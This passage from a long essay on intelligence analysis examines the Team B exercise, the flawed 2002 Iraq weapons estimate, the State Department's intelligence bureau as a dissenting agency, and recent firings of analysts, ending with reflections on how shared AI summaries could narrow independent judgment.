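Senator Gary Hart went further in his separate views, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He believed it had intimidated analysts with more balanced opinions. If he was right, adding Team B left the government with fewer independent judgments than before. The historian Anne Hessing Cahn titled her book on the episode *Killing Détente: The Right Attacks the CIA*. *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, discusses whether the panels helped bring about the military buildup of the 1980s.

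Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of Team B's members. The purpose, he wrote, was to learn why past estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. If a similar experiment had been run in 1962, it might have used analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Senator Malcolm Wallop added that the agencies had first said the Soviets would not try to match the American missile force, then that they were unlikely to exceed it by much, and then that they would not seek decisive superiority. He also objected that the committee had declined to judge which side was right, arguing that nobody can assess the quality of two estimates without asking which is more accurate.

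Wallop was right about that, and by his standard Team B's judgment of missile accuracy has held up badly. Moynihan's comparison also supports his case less than it seems to. Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that in 1957 the agencies projected up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when the real number was four. Doubters did not have to be brought in from outside, since Army and Navy intelligence had consistently given lower, more accurate figures. And a panel of known doubters helps only if the people who appoint it have guessed which way the estimate is wrong. In 1976 the board's members reasoned from the agencies' record of underestimating the Soviets, but by then the agencies were overestimating the accuracy of Soviet missiles.

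Pipes defended his panel in *Team B, The Reality Behind the Myth* (Commentary, 1986) and argued that American policy had itself moved away from the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council sent the article to all the national intelligence officers as worthwhile reading. *Team B*, an encyclopedia entry mirrored at exl.pages.dev, cites Garthoff's verdict that virtually all the panel's criticisms "proved to be wrong", and also a later defender who holds that Russian sources show it was "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". The defender's claim is most plausible for the charge of mirror-imaging. Analysts do tend to assume that foreign leaders reason as their own do, and the agencies needed to hear it, but that doesn't show that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war.

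### What a fair contest would have needed

An objection is weaker evidence of an error if the objector was likely to object anyway. When two independent judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time, an objection by the second raises the chance that the first is wrong from 20 to 50 percent. If the second is a panel that will object whatever it finds in the files, the chance stays at 20 percent. An official who heard in December 1976 that Pipes's panel disagreed with the agencies therefore learned almost nothing about the Soviet Union from the disagreement itself.

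People appointed to oppose an estimate are not giving an independent judgment of it. They can still be useful, because someone motivated to attack an estimate may find a weak assumption that the analysts who wrote it have stopped noticing. But the reader has to weigh their arguments and should not treat their dissent itself as evidence that the estimate is wrong. The same caution applies to the devil's advocates that Israeli military intelligence assigns and to AI models told to argue the other side.

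The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted future panels to be "broadly representative". An objection from such a panel would have been more informative, but, as Moynihan feared, a panel balanced member by member might have settled on the same cautious middle position as the agencies. Appointing two opposed panels, one to look for evidence of a graver threat and one for evidence of a milder threat, would also have provided balance. Officials could then have seen which panel forced the agencies to concede more. The agencies would also have needed to send analysts senior enough to argue with the panels as equals.

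Both sides should have written down how they would test their claims before they opened the files. This would have worked well for the accuracy dispute, because each side could have named a miss distance in meters and the observations that would change its mind. Latter's method was poorly suited to settling the matter because the available sensors could hardly have shown it to be wrong. The objectives panel gave dates for its near-term threat, but a forecast that a threat "crests" between 1980 and 1983 is hard to check unless someone has said beforehand what the Soviets would do in those years.

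The rules provided for a review by a panel of senior officials who used the estimates, after the papers had gone out. The reviewers could have judged then which side was clearer or more persuasive, but they would have had to wait years to learn which was more accurate. They would not have needed the Soviet archives, though. Podvig notes that in 1985 American intelligence revised its estimate of the miss distance of the SS-19, one of the improved missiles, from about 220 meters to about 390, which is within the range in the Soviet records. Someone tracking the accuracy of estimates could have gone back to the 1976 papers that year and told officials how much to trust the next panel that found the agencies complacent.

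## The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) was badly wrong even though two US government agencies rejected the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, and both put their objections in writing. The government did not have to recruit these critics, as it had for Team B, because they already worked for it.

President George W. Bush was asking Congress that autumn to authorize a war against Iraq, and several senators wanted an NIE before they voted. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the rush that followed. The drafters took much of the text from older papers and sent out a draft on September 23. They spent one day going over it with the agencies' analysts, and the agency heads approved it on October 1. It did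 not go to outside experts for the usual review. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council later said that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", since none of them held different views. But a 2004 New York Times investigation found that a Washington arms-control group, with help from Energy Department scientists, had begun publishing objections to the nuclear evidence on the day the draft went out.

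The agencies judged in the estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was building a drone, probably to spread biological agents. Most of them also judged that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. After the invasion of March 2003, a search team, the Iraq Survey Group, found no sign of a nuclear program after 1991, no stocks of biological weapons and no substantial stocks of chemical ones. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of an inquiry that Bush ordered, concludes that almost the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles able to fly farther than the UN allowed.

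### The aluminum tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a tube called a rotor. The heavier atoms drift toward the wall, so engineers can draw off gas richer in the lighter atoms that a bomb needs. In early 2001, US intelligence learned that Iraq wanted to buy 60,000 tubes made of a very hard aluminum alloy.

A CIA analyst whom The New York Times calls Joe had once tested and operated centrifuges, and he concluded that the tubes were rotors. In April 2001 the CIA told senior officials that the tubes had little other use. Its analysts argued that Iraq was demanding more precision than an ordinary rocket needs, and that the tubes matched a 1950s centrifuge designed by Gernot Zippe. They admitted the design was old, but they expected Iraq to build what it could manage without foreign help.

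The Energy Department, which builds centrifuges, objected the next day. Within weeks its analysts had a better explanation, that the tubes were for rockets. Iraq already made an 81-millimeter artillery rocket from tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions, 900 millimeters long with walls 3.3 millimeters thick. Zippe told Energy's experts that his rotor walls were never thicker than 1.1 millimeters. The tubes also had a protective coating that could react badly with uranium gas. According to the WMD Commission, Energy's laboratory at Oak Ridge found that a centrifuge made from such a tube would work, but so poorly that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make one bomb a year. Iraq had never built more than about a dozen prototypes.

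All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this in its reports. But whether the tubes could be used this way mattered much less than what Iraq intended to do with them. An Energy Department analyst, speaking to Senate investigators, compared using the tubes in centrifuges to turning a Yugo into a Cadillac, which is also possible in theory.

The CIA had some reason for its reading. Even the Energy Department thought the specifications looked excessive for a rocket, and the Iraq Survey Group later found drawings showing that Iraq had made earlier rockets from cruder tubes. Analysts in Washington could not have been expected to guess that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications partly to make the rockets more accurate and partly to look effective to a demanding boss.

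The CIA was more confident because it seemed to have a second expert opinion. The National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's authority on conventional weapons, judged that the tubes were highly unlikely to be rocket casings, partly because their walls were too thick. But its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. The Energy Department had published them in a 2001 report, which the analysts said they never received. The analysts worked independently, as a competing channel should, but without the most important fact in the dispute.

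The CIA passed up chances to find its mistake. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. It also tested the tubes' strength without inviting the Energy Department's experts. Joe told the Senate committee that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove", though his superiors say the remark was taken out of context.

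When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA and Army analysts called this a cover story and treated it as further evidence of a nuclear program. Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so the statement should not have changed their assessment.

### Niger and the Energy Department's vote

The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. One of its reasons was a false story about uranium from Niger.

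In October 2001 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger planned to sell Iraq several tons of uranium concentrate (yellowcake). In February 2002 the service supplied what it presented as the text of an agreement for 500 tons a year. The detail impressed analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's analytic service. The story also fit earlier reports that an Iraqi ambassador was planning a trip to Niger. He made the trip, but the former head of Iraq's uranium enrichment program told investigators after the war that its purpose was to invite Niger's president to Iraq. INR doubted the sale from the start, because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's uranium and Iraq would probably have been caught.

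The claim then reappeared in several places. Within a week of the CIA's February report, the DIA wrote its own paper based on it, without judging whether the report was credible. Vice President Dick Cheney read the DIA paper and asked the CIA what it thought, so the CIA had to assess a claim it had circulated itself. In September the British government said it had intelligence of Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium. The CIA persuaded Bush's staff to leave Niger out of an October speech, but in January 2003 Bush told Congress that the British had learned of such attempts. Nobody in US intelligence had asked him to remove the line.

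A listener could reasonably have thought that American and British services had each found the same thing. The American reports were based on forged documents, though Britain may have had other evidence, since its government later insisted that its information was credible. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the supposed sale. INR warned that month that they might be fake, but the CIA did not examine them for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, received copies, it recognized them at once as forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that the foreign service's reports had been based on the same forgeries, and withdrew them in April 2003.

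The uranium story appeared in the body of the October estimate but not among its key judgments. Most agencies gave the story little weight, though the Department of Energy gave it more.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Did the reports of African uranium count? | Had Iraq restarted its nuclear program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Energy | No, for rockets | Yes | Yes |
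| INR | No, for rockets | No, "highly dubious" | Not shown |

Energy gave the same answer as the CIA in the last column, but the government's centrifuge experts did not believe the CIA's main evidence, and the CIA put little weight on part of Energy's. Both the CIA and Energy also cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and machine tools and its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together. The WMD Commission found that this shared evidence did not make a persuasive case, and it called Energy's position flawed.

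Energy's representative at the drafting meetings had run its intelligence office for only five months, and some laboratory officials blamed his inexperience for the department's agreement that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The department's analyst at those meetings told the WMD Commission that nobody had pressed Energy to agree, but conceded that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq had not revived the program.

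### Curveball

The agencies had many reports about Iraq's biological weapons but very few sources. In early 2000 German intelligence began passing on claims from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who described truck-mounted factories for making biological agents. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, but they sent their notes to the DIA's human-intelligence service, which had circulated almost 100 reports from him by September 2001.

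Nobody on the American side properly vetted Curveball. The DIA's officers thought of themselves as a "conduit" and believed that analysts should decide whether a source was credible. The analysts could check whether a germ factory on a truck was technically possible and whether a building stood where Curveball said it did, but they had no way of knowing whether he had ever seen such a factory. A manager in the CIA's operations branch said he should not be relied on. She remembers the head of the branch telling her that this was for the analysts to judge, but the branch head does not recall the meeting.

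Meanwhile the agencies stopped warning that they were relying on one person. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had made biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts were writing that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told senators "we know" that Iraq had built mobile factories. In the October estimate, the agencies said with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and they cited multiple sources for the claim about mobile factories.

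Apart from Curveball there were three such sources, and each had supplied one report. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and analysts started using it again in July. Another took back his story after the war. Several allied services had met in 2001 and judged Curveball's main claims reliable, but treating their agreement as further support was a form of double counting, because they were vouching for the same man. When troops found two suspicious trailers after the invasion, it was again Curveball who looked at photographs and recognized parts like those he had described. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

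Some people had doubts about Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the trucks used, but analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. Another allied service told the CIA in April 2002 that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. That autumn, a German intelligence officer told the head of a CIA operations division over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. The division head passed this on but thought it was "no big deal". He assumed that the agencies had other good sources, because their reports hid how much depended on Curveball.

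At a meeting in December, the manager from the operations branch argued with a CIA weapons analyst about whether to trust Curveball. The deputy director's assistant, who had called the meeting, relied on the analyst because she knew the case best. Nobody had told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the doubts when he presented the mobile factories to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. The division head says he had warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, but McLaughlin does not remember it. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

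The claim that Iraq had biological weapons was wrong, but the key judgments record no dissent from it. Anyone who read only those pages would have seen no sign of the error.

### Judgments built on other judgments

The estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons shows another way uncertainty can get lost. The agencies wrote that Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence traced this largely to analysts' belief that Iraq had been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They believed this because they had seen a type of tanker truck they considered a possible sign of chemical or biological activity.

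The committee calls this "layering". A reader who saw only the final judgment could not have known that it began with a truck. Layering can be a sound way to reason, but analysts have to carry the doubt in each step over to the next. Suppose the truck had an 80 percent chance of indicating weapons activity, any such activity had an 80 percent chance of being a shipment, and any such shipment had an 80 percent chance of meaning new production. The chance that all three inferences were right would be only 51 percent.

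The Air Force dissented from the judgment about the drone, writing that such a small aircraft was probably meant for reconnaissance. An INR analyst also disagreed with the majority but did not join the Air Force's footnote. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report, quotes him as saying this was probably because of "the speed of the process". His case supports Robert Carlin's point that a missing footnote does not prove agreement. Several analysts also regretted that the key judgments stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, without "we judge". But most said that more time would not have changed their conclusions, and the committee agreed that haste did not cause the fundamental mistakes.

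The Senate Intelligence Committee blamed "group think", a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programs. The presumption grew out of the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than any intelligence service had thought. Analysts did not want to be fooled again, and they came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. The CIA had procedures for challenging such assumptions, including devil's advocates and "red teams" of analysts assigned to argue the other side, but the committee found that nobody used them. The WMD Commission similarly wrote that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments.

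### What happened to the dissents

The nuclear dispute went on for well over a year before it appeared in an estimate. According to The New York Times, the CIA wrote at least 15 reports on the tubes between April 2001 and September 2002. Several congressional and intelligence officials with access to the reports said the CIA did not tell senior officials of Energy's objections in any of them. CIA officials disputed this and said they had also explained the disagreement in briefings. Tenet told the Senate committee that he had not known of the disagreement until September 2002. A committee of nuclear experts from across the government, which existed to settle such disputes, met once, in August. Its members postponed the next meeting and did not meet again before the estimate came out.

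The key judgments of the classified estimate included Energy's dissent as one sentence in parentheses and INR's as two paragraphs at the end. The drafters put the fuller dissents in a ten-page annex near the back, along with INR's comments on African uranium. INR wrote that Iraq was making "at least a limited effort" to acquire nuclear capabilities, but that the evidence did not show a comprehensive program to build a weapon. INR's assessment was much closer to the truth than the majority's, though it still overstated Iraq's nuclear activity.

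Bush also received a one-page summary of the estimate. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that the summary described most agencies as linking the tubes to uranium enrichment, while INR and Energy thought they were more likely for conventional weapons. Senior officials told Waas that Bush had read the page in Tenet's presence. Even the most condensed version of the estimate therefore included the dispute, but it did not indicate how much weight to give each side. At the drafting meeting, the agencies responsible for intercepts and satellite imagery had sided with the CIA and the DIA, which made the vote on the tubes four to two. Energy knew far more about centrifuges than the intercept and imagery agencies did, but a simple count gave its view no extra weight.

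The CIA's public version was longer than a page but left out more of the disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the two texts. For the public one, the CIA removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five main findings, along with the table showing how confident the agencies were. It also dropped the named dissents of Energy, INR and the Air Force. Where the agencies had disagreed, readers usually learned only what "most analysts" thought. They learned that "some" analysts believed the aluminum tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but not who those analysts were. But the CIA also left out details that would have made Iraq look more dangerous, such as the figure of 500 tons of chemical agents and a claim about genetically engineered germs.

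These changes mattered because the public version appeared a week before Congress voted. Senator John Kerry, who had not read the classified estimate, cited the CIA's public report when he explained his vote for the war. He said that, according to the report, all US intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. His statement did not mention that the government's own centrifuge experts doubted the best evidence for this.

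### Missing channels or ignored ones

One explanation for the failure, that the government lacked competing channels, fits the biological weapons case fairly well. After UN inspectors left in 1998, the United States had no human source inside Iraq reporting on these weapons. Managers told collectors to look for hidden stocks, not to find out whether any existed. INR, which objected strongly to the nuclear claims, recorded no dissent in the key judgments on biological weapons. More analysts reading Curveball's reports would have helped little, because they would all have relied on the same false source.

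The other explanation is that competing channels existed but the CIA and senior officials discounted them. This explanation fits the nuclear case better. The New York Times rejects the committee's diagnosis of group think for the tubes, because the experts argued bitterly about them. Energy, INR, the IAEA and British experts all thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges or would need heavy modification. The diagnosis describes the CIA's weapons analysts and their managers better than the government as a whole. Curveball's case partly fits this explanation too, since people in the CIA and in the German service that questioned him distrusted him.

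A fused picture that shows one answer hides no rival judgment if none exists, as was nearly true of the biological weapons. In that case, its users need to know how many original sources support the answer. A good fusion system might have done better here than the committee that wrote the estimate, because it could have traced nearly 100 reports to one man, Curveball, and deleted the known fabricator's report from every later paper at once. It could not have questioned Curveball, but it might have shown the CIA's division head that almost everything depended on him.

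A single answer would have done more damage in the nuclear dispute. A system that combined the agencies' conclusions would have reported that every agency except INR thought the program had restarted. It would have hidden Energy's rejection of the tubes as evidence of this, the objection officials most needed to hear. But combining the agencies' evidence would have helped, because the Army's analysts would have seen the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. The tubes dispute is therefore a reason to share evidence widely but record each agency's conclusion separately, with the evidence for it.

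Officials can still ignore a dissent they have read. Days after receiving his summary, Bush cited the tubes in a speech in Cincinnati as evidence of a nuclear program and did not mention the disagreement. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, also knew of the dispute. He later gave his doubts about the tubes as one reason he had voted against the war.

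## The State Department's intelligence bureau as a dissenting agency

INR, with its small staff, had been dissenting from other agencies' estimates for decades before it rejected the nuclear case against Iraq in 2002. Beck (2005), in *The Bureau of Intelligence and Research and Washington Politics*, writes that it never had more than about 350 people, including support staff. The bureau grew out of the research branch of America's wartime spy agency. Prados, in *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War*, describes its staff and budget as "dwarfed" by the CIA's. Around 1960, the CIA was paying about half the bureau's salaries in return for reference works on foreign countries. INR then gave up the money to concentrate on advising the secretary of state. At the height of the Vietnam War, it had four analysts on South Vietnam and two on the North.

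INR has no spies or satellites, so its analysts read what other agencies collect, along with cables from American diplomats. INR is therefore a good place to look for independent judgment based on shared evidence.

### Where independence could come from

INR analysts tend to stay on one subject for a long time. Beck quotes an envious CIA official saying of INR's long-serving staff that "we have no such corporate memory at CIA". Louis Sarris was INR's lead analyst on South Vietnam for thirteen years. David Abramson covered Central Asia for twelve years and Russian foreign policy for eight, according to his own account in *How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency*. Such experience works like a separate method, because the analyst can compare a new report with what the same leaders did ten years earlier. It can also make an analyst slow to notice that a country has changed.

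INR recruits no informants, so its analysts have less reason to believe or defend a source than a CIA officer who has spent years cultivating him. But they also can't question the source, so the bureau should be better at catching bad inferences than bad sources. Its record on Iraq fits this, since it rejected the claim that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for uranium enrichment but recorded no dissent in the key judgments on biological weapons.

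INR also has no weapons program whose funding depends on a threat. In the 1950s, when the Air Force and others feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in bombers and then in missiles, the bureau was less pessimistic than either the military or the CIA. During the Vietnam War, INR often went against the State Department's own interests, though it might be expected to favor what its diplomats want. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted an aggressive policy, and he circulated his analysts' papers even though they kept casting doubt on it. His tolerance may have mattered as much as anything in the bureau's design.

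INR's small size probably both helps and hurts it. Fewer people handle each judgment, and Beck notes that INR's authors were identifiable while the CIA's were anonymous. But Abramson says that, unlike the CIA and the DIA, INR has no analysts whose subjects overlap. Nobody inside the bureau can easily check the one Ukraine specialist, and if that person leaves, the State Department loses its separate judgment of Ukraine.

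### Vietnam

The clearest case of INR reading shared evidence differently came in October 1963. The US military was reporting steady progress against the Communist insurgents in South Vietnam. Sarris used the military's own statistics to compare the months before and after a political crisis that had begun that spring. Insurgent attacks had risen since July, while the numbers of prisoners, defectors and captured weapons had all fallen. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that civilians should not be judging military progress. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara offered to drop the matter if Rusk would say that the State Department did not issue military appraisals without consulting the Pentagon. Rusk gave that assurance but never enforced it.

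An earlier objection had backfired in the spring of 1963. The CIA's drafters had written a fairly pessimistic estimate of South Vietnam's prospects, and INR objected that it was not pessimistic enough. The dispute led John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, to order a complete rewrite based on interviews with officials who had served in Vietnam. Most of these officials came from the military and the CIA's operations branch, and the new version predicted great progress. It was soon obviously wrong, and that summer the agencies issued a gloomier estimate that copied long passages from INR's reports.

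In 1964 and 1965 the main questions were whether bombing would make North Vietnam back down and whether China would enter the war. The military, and often the CIA, expected bombing to produce concessions. INR dissented several times, and in June 1965 the other agencies came to agree with it. Prados thinks this may have been the bureau's finest hour, but its record on China is mixed. In September 1965 the majority doubted that Hanoi and Beijing had an agreed plan for Chinese aircraft to intervene from bases in China. INR thought it "almost certain" that the two had prepared together, and it wrote a sixteen-paragraph alternative that took up nearly half the estimate.

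The two governments had agreed that spring that China would send pilots and fly fighters over North Vietnam, but China never sent them. Two of the INR analysts later conceded that they had perhaps gone too far, but argued that they had been wrong for the right reasons. Prados gives several explanations, including the turmoil of China's Cultural Revolution and the caution that INR's own warnings encouraged in Washington. The caution is a plausible explanation, since a warning can look mistaken if heeding it prevents what it predicted. The Cultural Revolution can at most explain why China did not change its mind again, because it began in 1966 and, by Prados's own account, China apparently told Hanoi in July 1965 that air intervention was inappropriate. When INR wrote its long dissent, it was right about the plan, but China had probably dropped the air part two months earlier.

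INR also made plainer mistakes. It treated the southern insurgents and the North Vietnamese government as a single actor, despite their real differences. In early 1965, it briefly doubted that North Vietnamese regular troops were fighting in the South, until American allies captured some. Like the other agencies, it failed to foresee the nationwide Tet Offensive of January 1968. It also missed the last wave of that year's attacks, in August, which other agencies had anticipated.

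Thomas Hughes, who ran INR for most of this period, said in 1991 that officials "got impatient" with the disputes. McNamara started asking for his own estimates. If officials respond to disagreement by looking for an adviser who gives one answer, a dissenting agency can lose its readers even when its dissents are good.

### Ukraine and the problem of remembered successes

INR's more recent reputation rests partly on Ukraine. According to Traders Union's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee opens hearing on State Department and ambassador nominees*, the committee's chairman, Jim Risch, said in June 2026 that only INR had correctly assessed the likely course of Russia's invasion. He presumably meant that INR expected Ukraine to hold out when other agencies expected it to fall quickly. Abramson credits the bureau with a key role in the US warnings in 2021 that Russia was about to invade, which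 were a joint effort and not a dissent. Both men admire INR. Because the assessments are classified, outsiders cannot check how confident the bureau was or whether another agency came close, so Risch's claim that INR alone was right deserves the most caution.

The larger problem is how people choose the cases. Beck studies Vietnam and Iraq, two of the most famous failures of American intelligence, and concludes that INR was "the most accurate yet the most ignored" agency in at least those two. When the majority is badly wrong, any agency that disagreed with it has a good chance of looking accurate.

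Suppose INR and the majority are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, like those of the two judges in the earlier calculation. A historian who studied only the majority's failures would find INR right 80 percent of the time, while one who counted every dissent would find it right half the time, no more often than the majority.

The dissents are still useful, because an agency that is right in half its disputes with an equally accurate majority catches most of the majority's errors. But Vietnam and Iraq don't show that INR has better judgment than the majority. Showing that would require a list of all INR's assessments, written down before the outcomes were known and scored by someone outside the bureau.

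The bureau once attempted something like this. In 1968 Hughes commissioned a review of its Vietnam judgments through the decade. Dorothy Avery, one of its two authors, had been INR's main analyst on North Vietnam, so she was partly evaluating her own work. The review admitted some misses, but it also treated a reported North Vietnamese attack on American ships on August 4, 1964, as real, when no attack had happened.

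### Layoffs at the State Department

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan to cut the department's US-based staff by 15 percent. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) quotes his complaint about a "bloated bureaucracy that stifles innovation". On July 11 the department began dismissing more than 1,300 people, the Associated Press reported (Lee, 2025). Merry Walker, a foreign service officer who had worked in a technology office at the department, told FedScoop that she saw the logic in reorganizing because some science and technology work overlapped, but that the cuts surprised her.

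Abramson writes that the department fired six of his INR colleagues that day, including five senior analysts averaging 15 years' experience. Among the six were the bureau's only specialist on US relations with Russia and an analyst who had just become its only specialist on Ukrainian politics. The Kyiv Independent, citing the New York Times, reported that several INR employees still worked on Russia and Ukraine and that the total number fired was unclear. The total was still unclear the next year. In written questions to the nominee to lead INR, published as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Department of State Intelligence and Research Mission and Resources* (2026), Senator Mark Warner noted that the department had not answered the committee's requests for information about the layoffs' effect on the bureau.

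INR's Russia specialist duplicates several at the CIA. Removing such overlap is a reasonable way to save money, but it is a poor test of whether to keep an intelligence analyst, because the reason to employ another specialist is to catch errors the others miss.

Abramson resigned soon after the layoffs, partly because he feared that the bureau's leaders might change its conclusions to suit policy. He does not say that they did so while he was there. He now belongs to a group of former officials that criticizes the administration.

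The nominee, Michael Vance, had been an INR analyst and had twice served at the National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates. He had also advised the vice president since January 2025. In his answers, he called protecting INR's independence a core responsibility and said that policymakers benefit when analysts state their disagreements clearly, such as in "clearly delineated dissenting views". Senator Angus King's office complained that Vance promised independence at his hearing and then avoided a question about the result of the 2020 presidential election. Vance took over in August 2026. A month later, Intelligence Online's *Nouveau changement au sein du renseignement diplomatique* (2026) reported that staff changes were continuing.

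### The Venezuela assessment

The sharpest confrontation over a finding took place outside INR, at the National Intelligence Council. The White House wanted to use the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, against members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. Its argument depended on a link between the gang and Venezuela's government. In February 2025 the council judged that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang's activities in the United States.

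Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* describes what followed. The chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the council's leaders to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. In April the council finished a version with softer language but the same conclusion. It became public in early May through a freedom-of-information request, and within days Gabbard fired the council's acting chair and his deputy. She also moved the council from CIA headquarters to her own offices, and a new group began reviewing sensitive assessments before the agencies formally discussed them.

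Gabbard's deputy chief of staff called the dismissed officials "Biden holdovers" and said Gabbard had removed them for "politicizing intelligence". Gabbard had described the leak of the February text in similar words. CIA Director John Ratcliffe told the cabinet that he was restructuring his agency to end well-documented politicization by "bad actors in the past". Officials can reasonably worry about politicization, since analysts can have political views and selective leaks can serve those views. But these charges concern the analysts' motives, and a biased analyst can still be right about a gang. If Gabbard thought the reasoning was poor, she could have asked a second team to assess the same evidence and published both answers. Firing the leaders after they stood by their conclusion gave other analysts reason to expect the same treatment.

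Gabbard resigned in 2026, and in June the acting director, Bill Pulte, removed about 50 people from the office, according to DiMolfetta's *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (2026). Curlee and Feinberg write in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (2026) that he dismissed at least 21 career staff of the National Intelligence Council, "all but liquidating" it. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) gives a milder account, citing a source who said those removed had no tasks or outdated ones. If these counts cover the same people, most of the council's analysts kept their jobs elsewhere, but the council, which brings the agencies' views together, still lost them. By November, Jay Clayton was the new director, and the CIA was reluctant to lend the council replacements, according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026).

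Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that such firings teach analysts to keep quiet. This would suppress dissents and also make INR's apparent agreement less reliable. In the earlier calculation, if INR always objects when it disagrees, the majority is wrong on about 6 percent of the questions where INR is silent. If INR withholds half of its objections, that figure rises to about 14 percent. The president would then have less reason to trust a judgment that carries no dissenting footnote, but couldn't tell from the page that INR was withholding objections.

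### Drafting from the same AI summaries

Few facts about INR's use of AI are public. Brian Lessenberry has served as the bureau's chief AI officer, according to The Cipher Brief's *Brian Lessenberry*. Federal News Network's *State’s OSINT strategy aims to serve diplomats’ demand for unclassified assessments* reported that the bureau's strategy for using public information described generative AI as having potential. The wider State Department has an in-house chatbot, StateChat, built with technology from Palantir and Microsoft, and Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) describes a plan to use it to choose members of promotion panels. TMF's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* describes an $18.2 million federal investment meant to relieve diplomats of writing and research, much of it for cables.

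None of this shows that INR's analysts write their assessments from the same AI summaries as the CIA or the DIA. The effect of doing so can only be inferred, but the bureau's history gives some guidance. In 1963 the military reported progress, but Sarris found the opposite in the monthly figures in its reports. A program that summarized those reports would probably have repeated the claim of progress. If Sarris had received only the summary, he would have had the same evidence as everyone else and would have lacked the figures that led him to a different conclusion. A milder version of this problem could affect the diplomats' cables, because a model that helps write many of them may leave out unusual details that a specialist would have noticed.

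AI could also make INR a stronger critic. When the agencies argued in the late 1960s about how many North Vietnamese troops were entering the South, the CIA had what one INR veteran called platoons of analysts on the data, while INR had one or two people and could only look for inconsistencies in the finished reports. A model working through the original reports on INR's instructions could have closed much of that gap. It might also have found Sarris's trends in seconds, if someone had thought to ask. These benefits depend heavily on whether INR can query the original reports itself. Vance acknowledged that computer problems and secrecy restrictions have limited its analysts' access to other agencies' reporting in "particularly acute ways". Without that access, analysts may have to rely on the shared summary.

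During the Vietnam War, Allen Whiting, who ran INR's Far East office, sat in on the morning intelligence briefing of the admiral in charge of bombing North Vietnam. He noticed that the maps left out new airfields in southern China, from which Chinese fighters might have joined the war. The admiral liked to invite guests, and his staff had removed the most secret material because they did not know the guests' clearances. The admiral may never have seen that material himself. Whiting noticed the omission because he had been following the airfields' construction for his own work. An analyst who had learned about the region from the briefing would have had no reason to think anything was missing.

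## Merging and separating agencies in the United States and Israel

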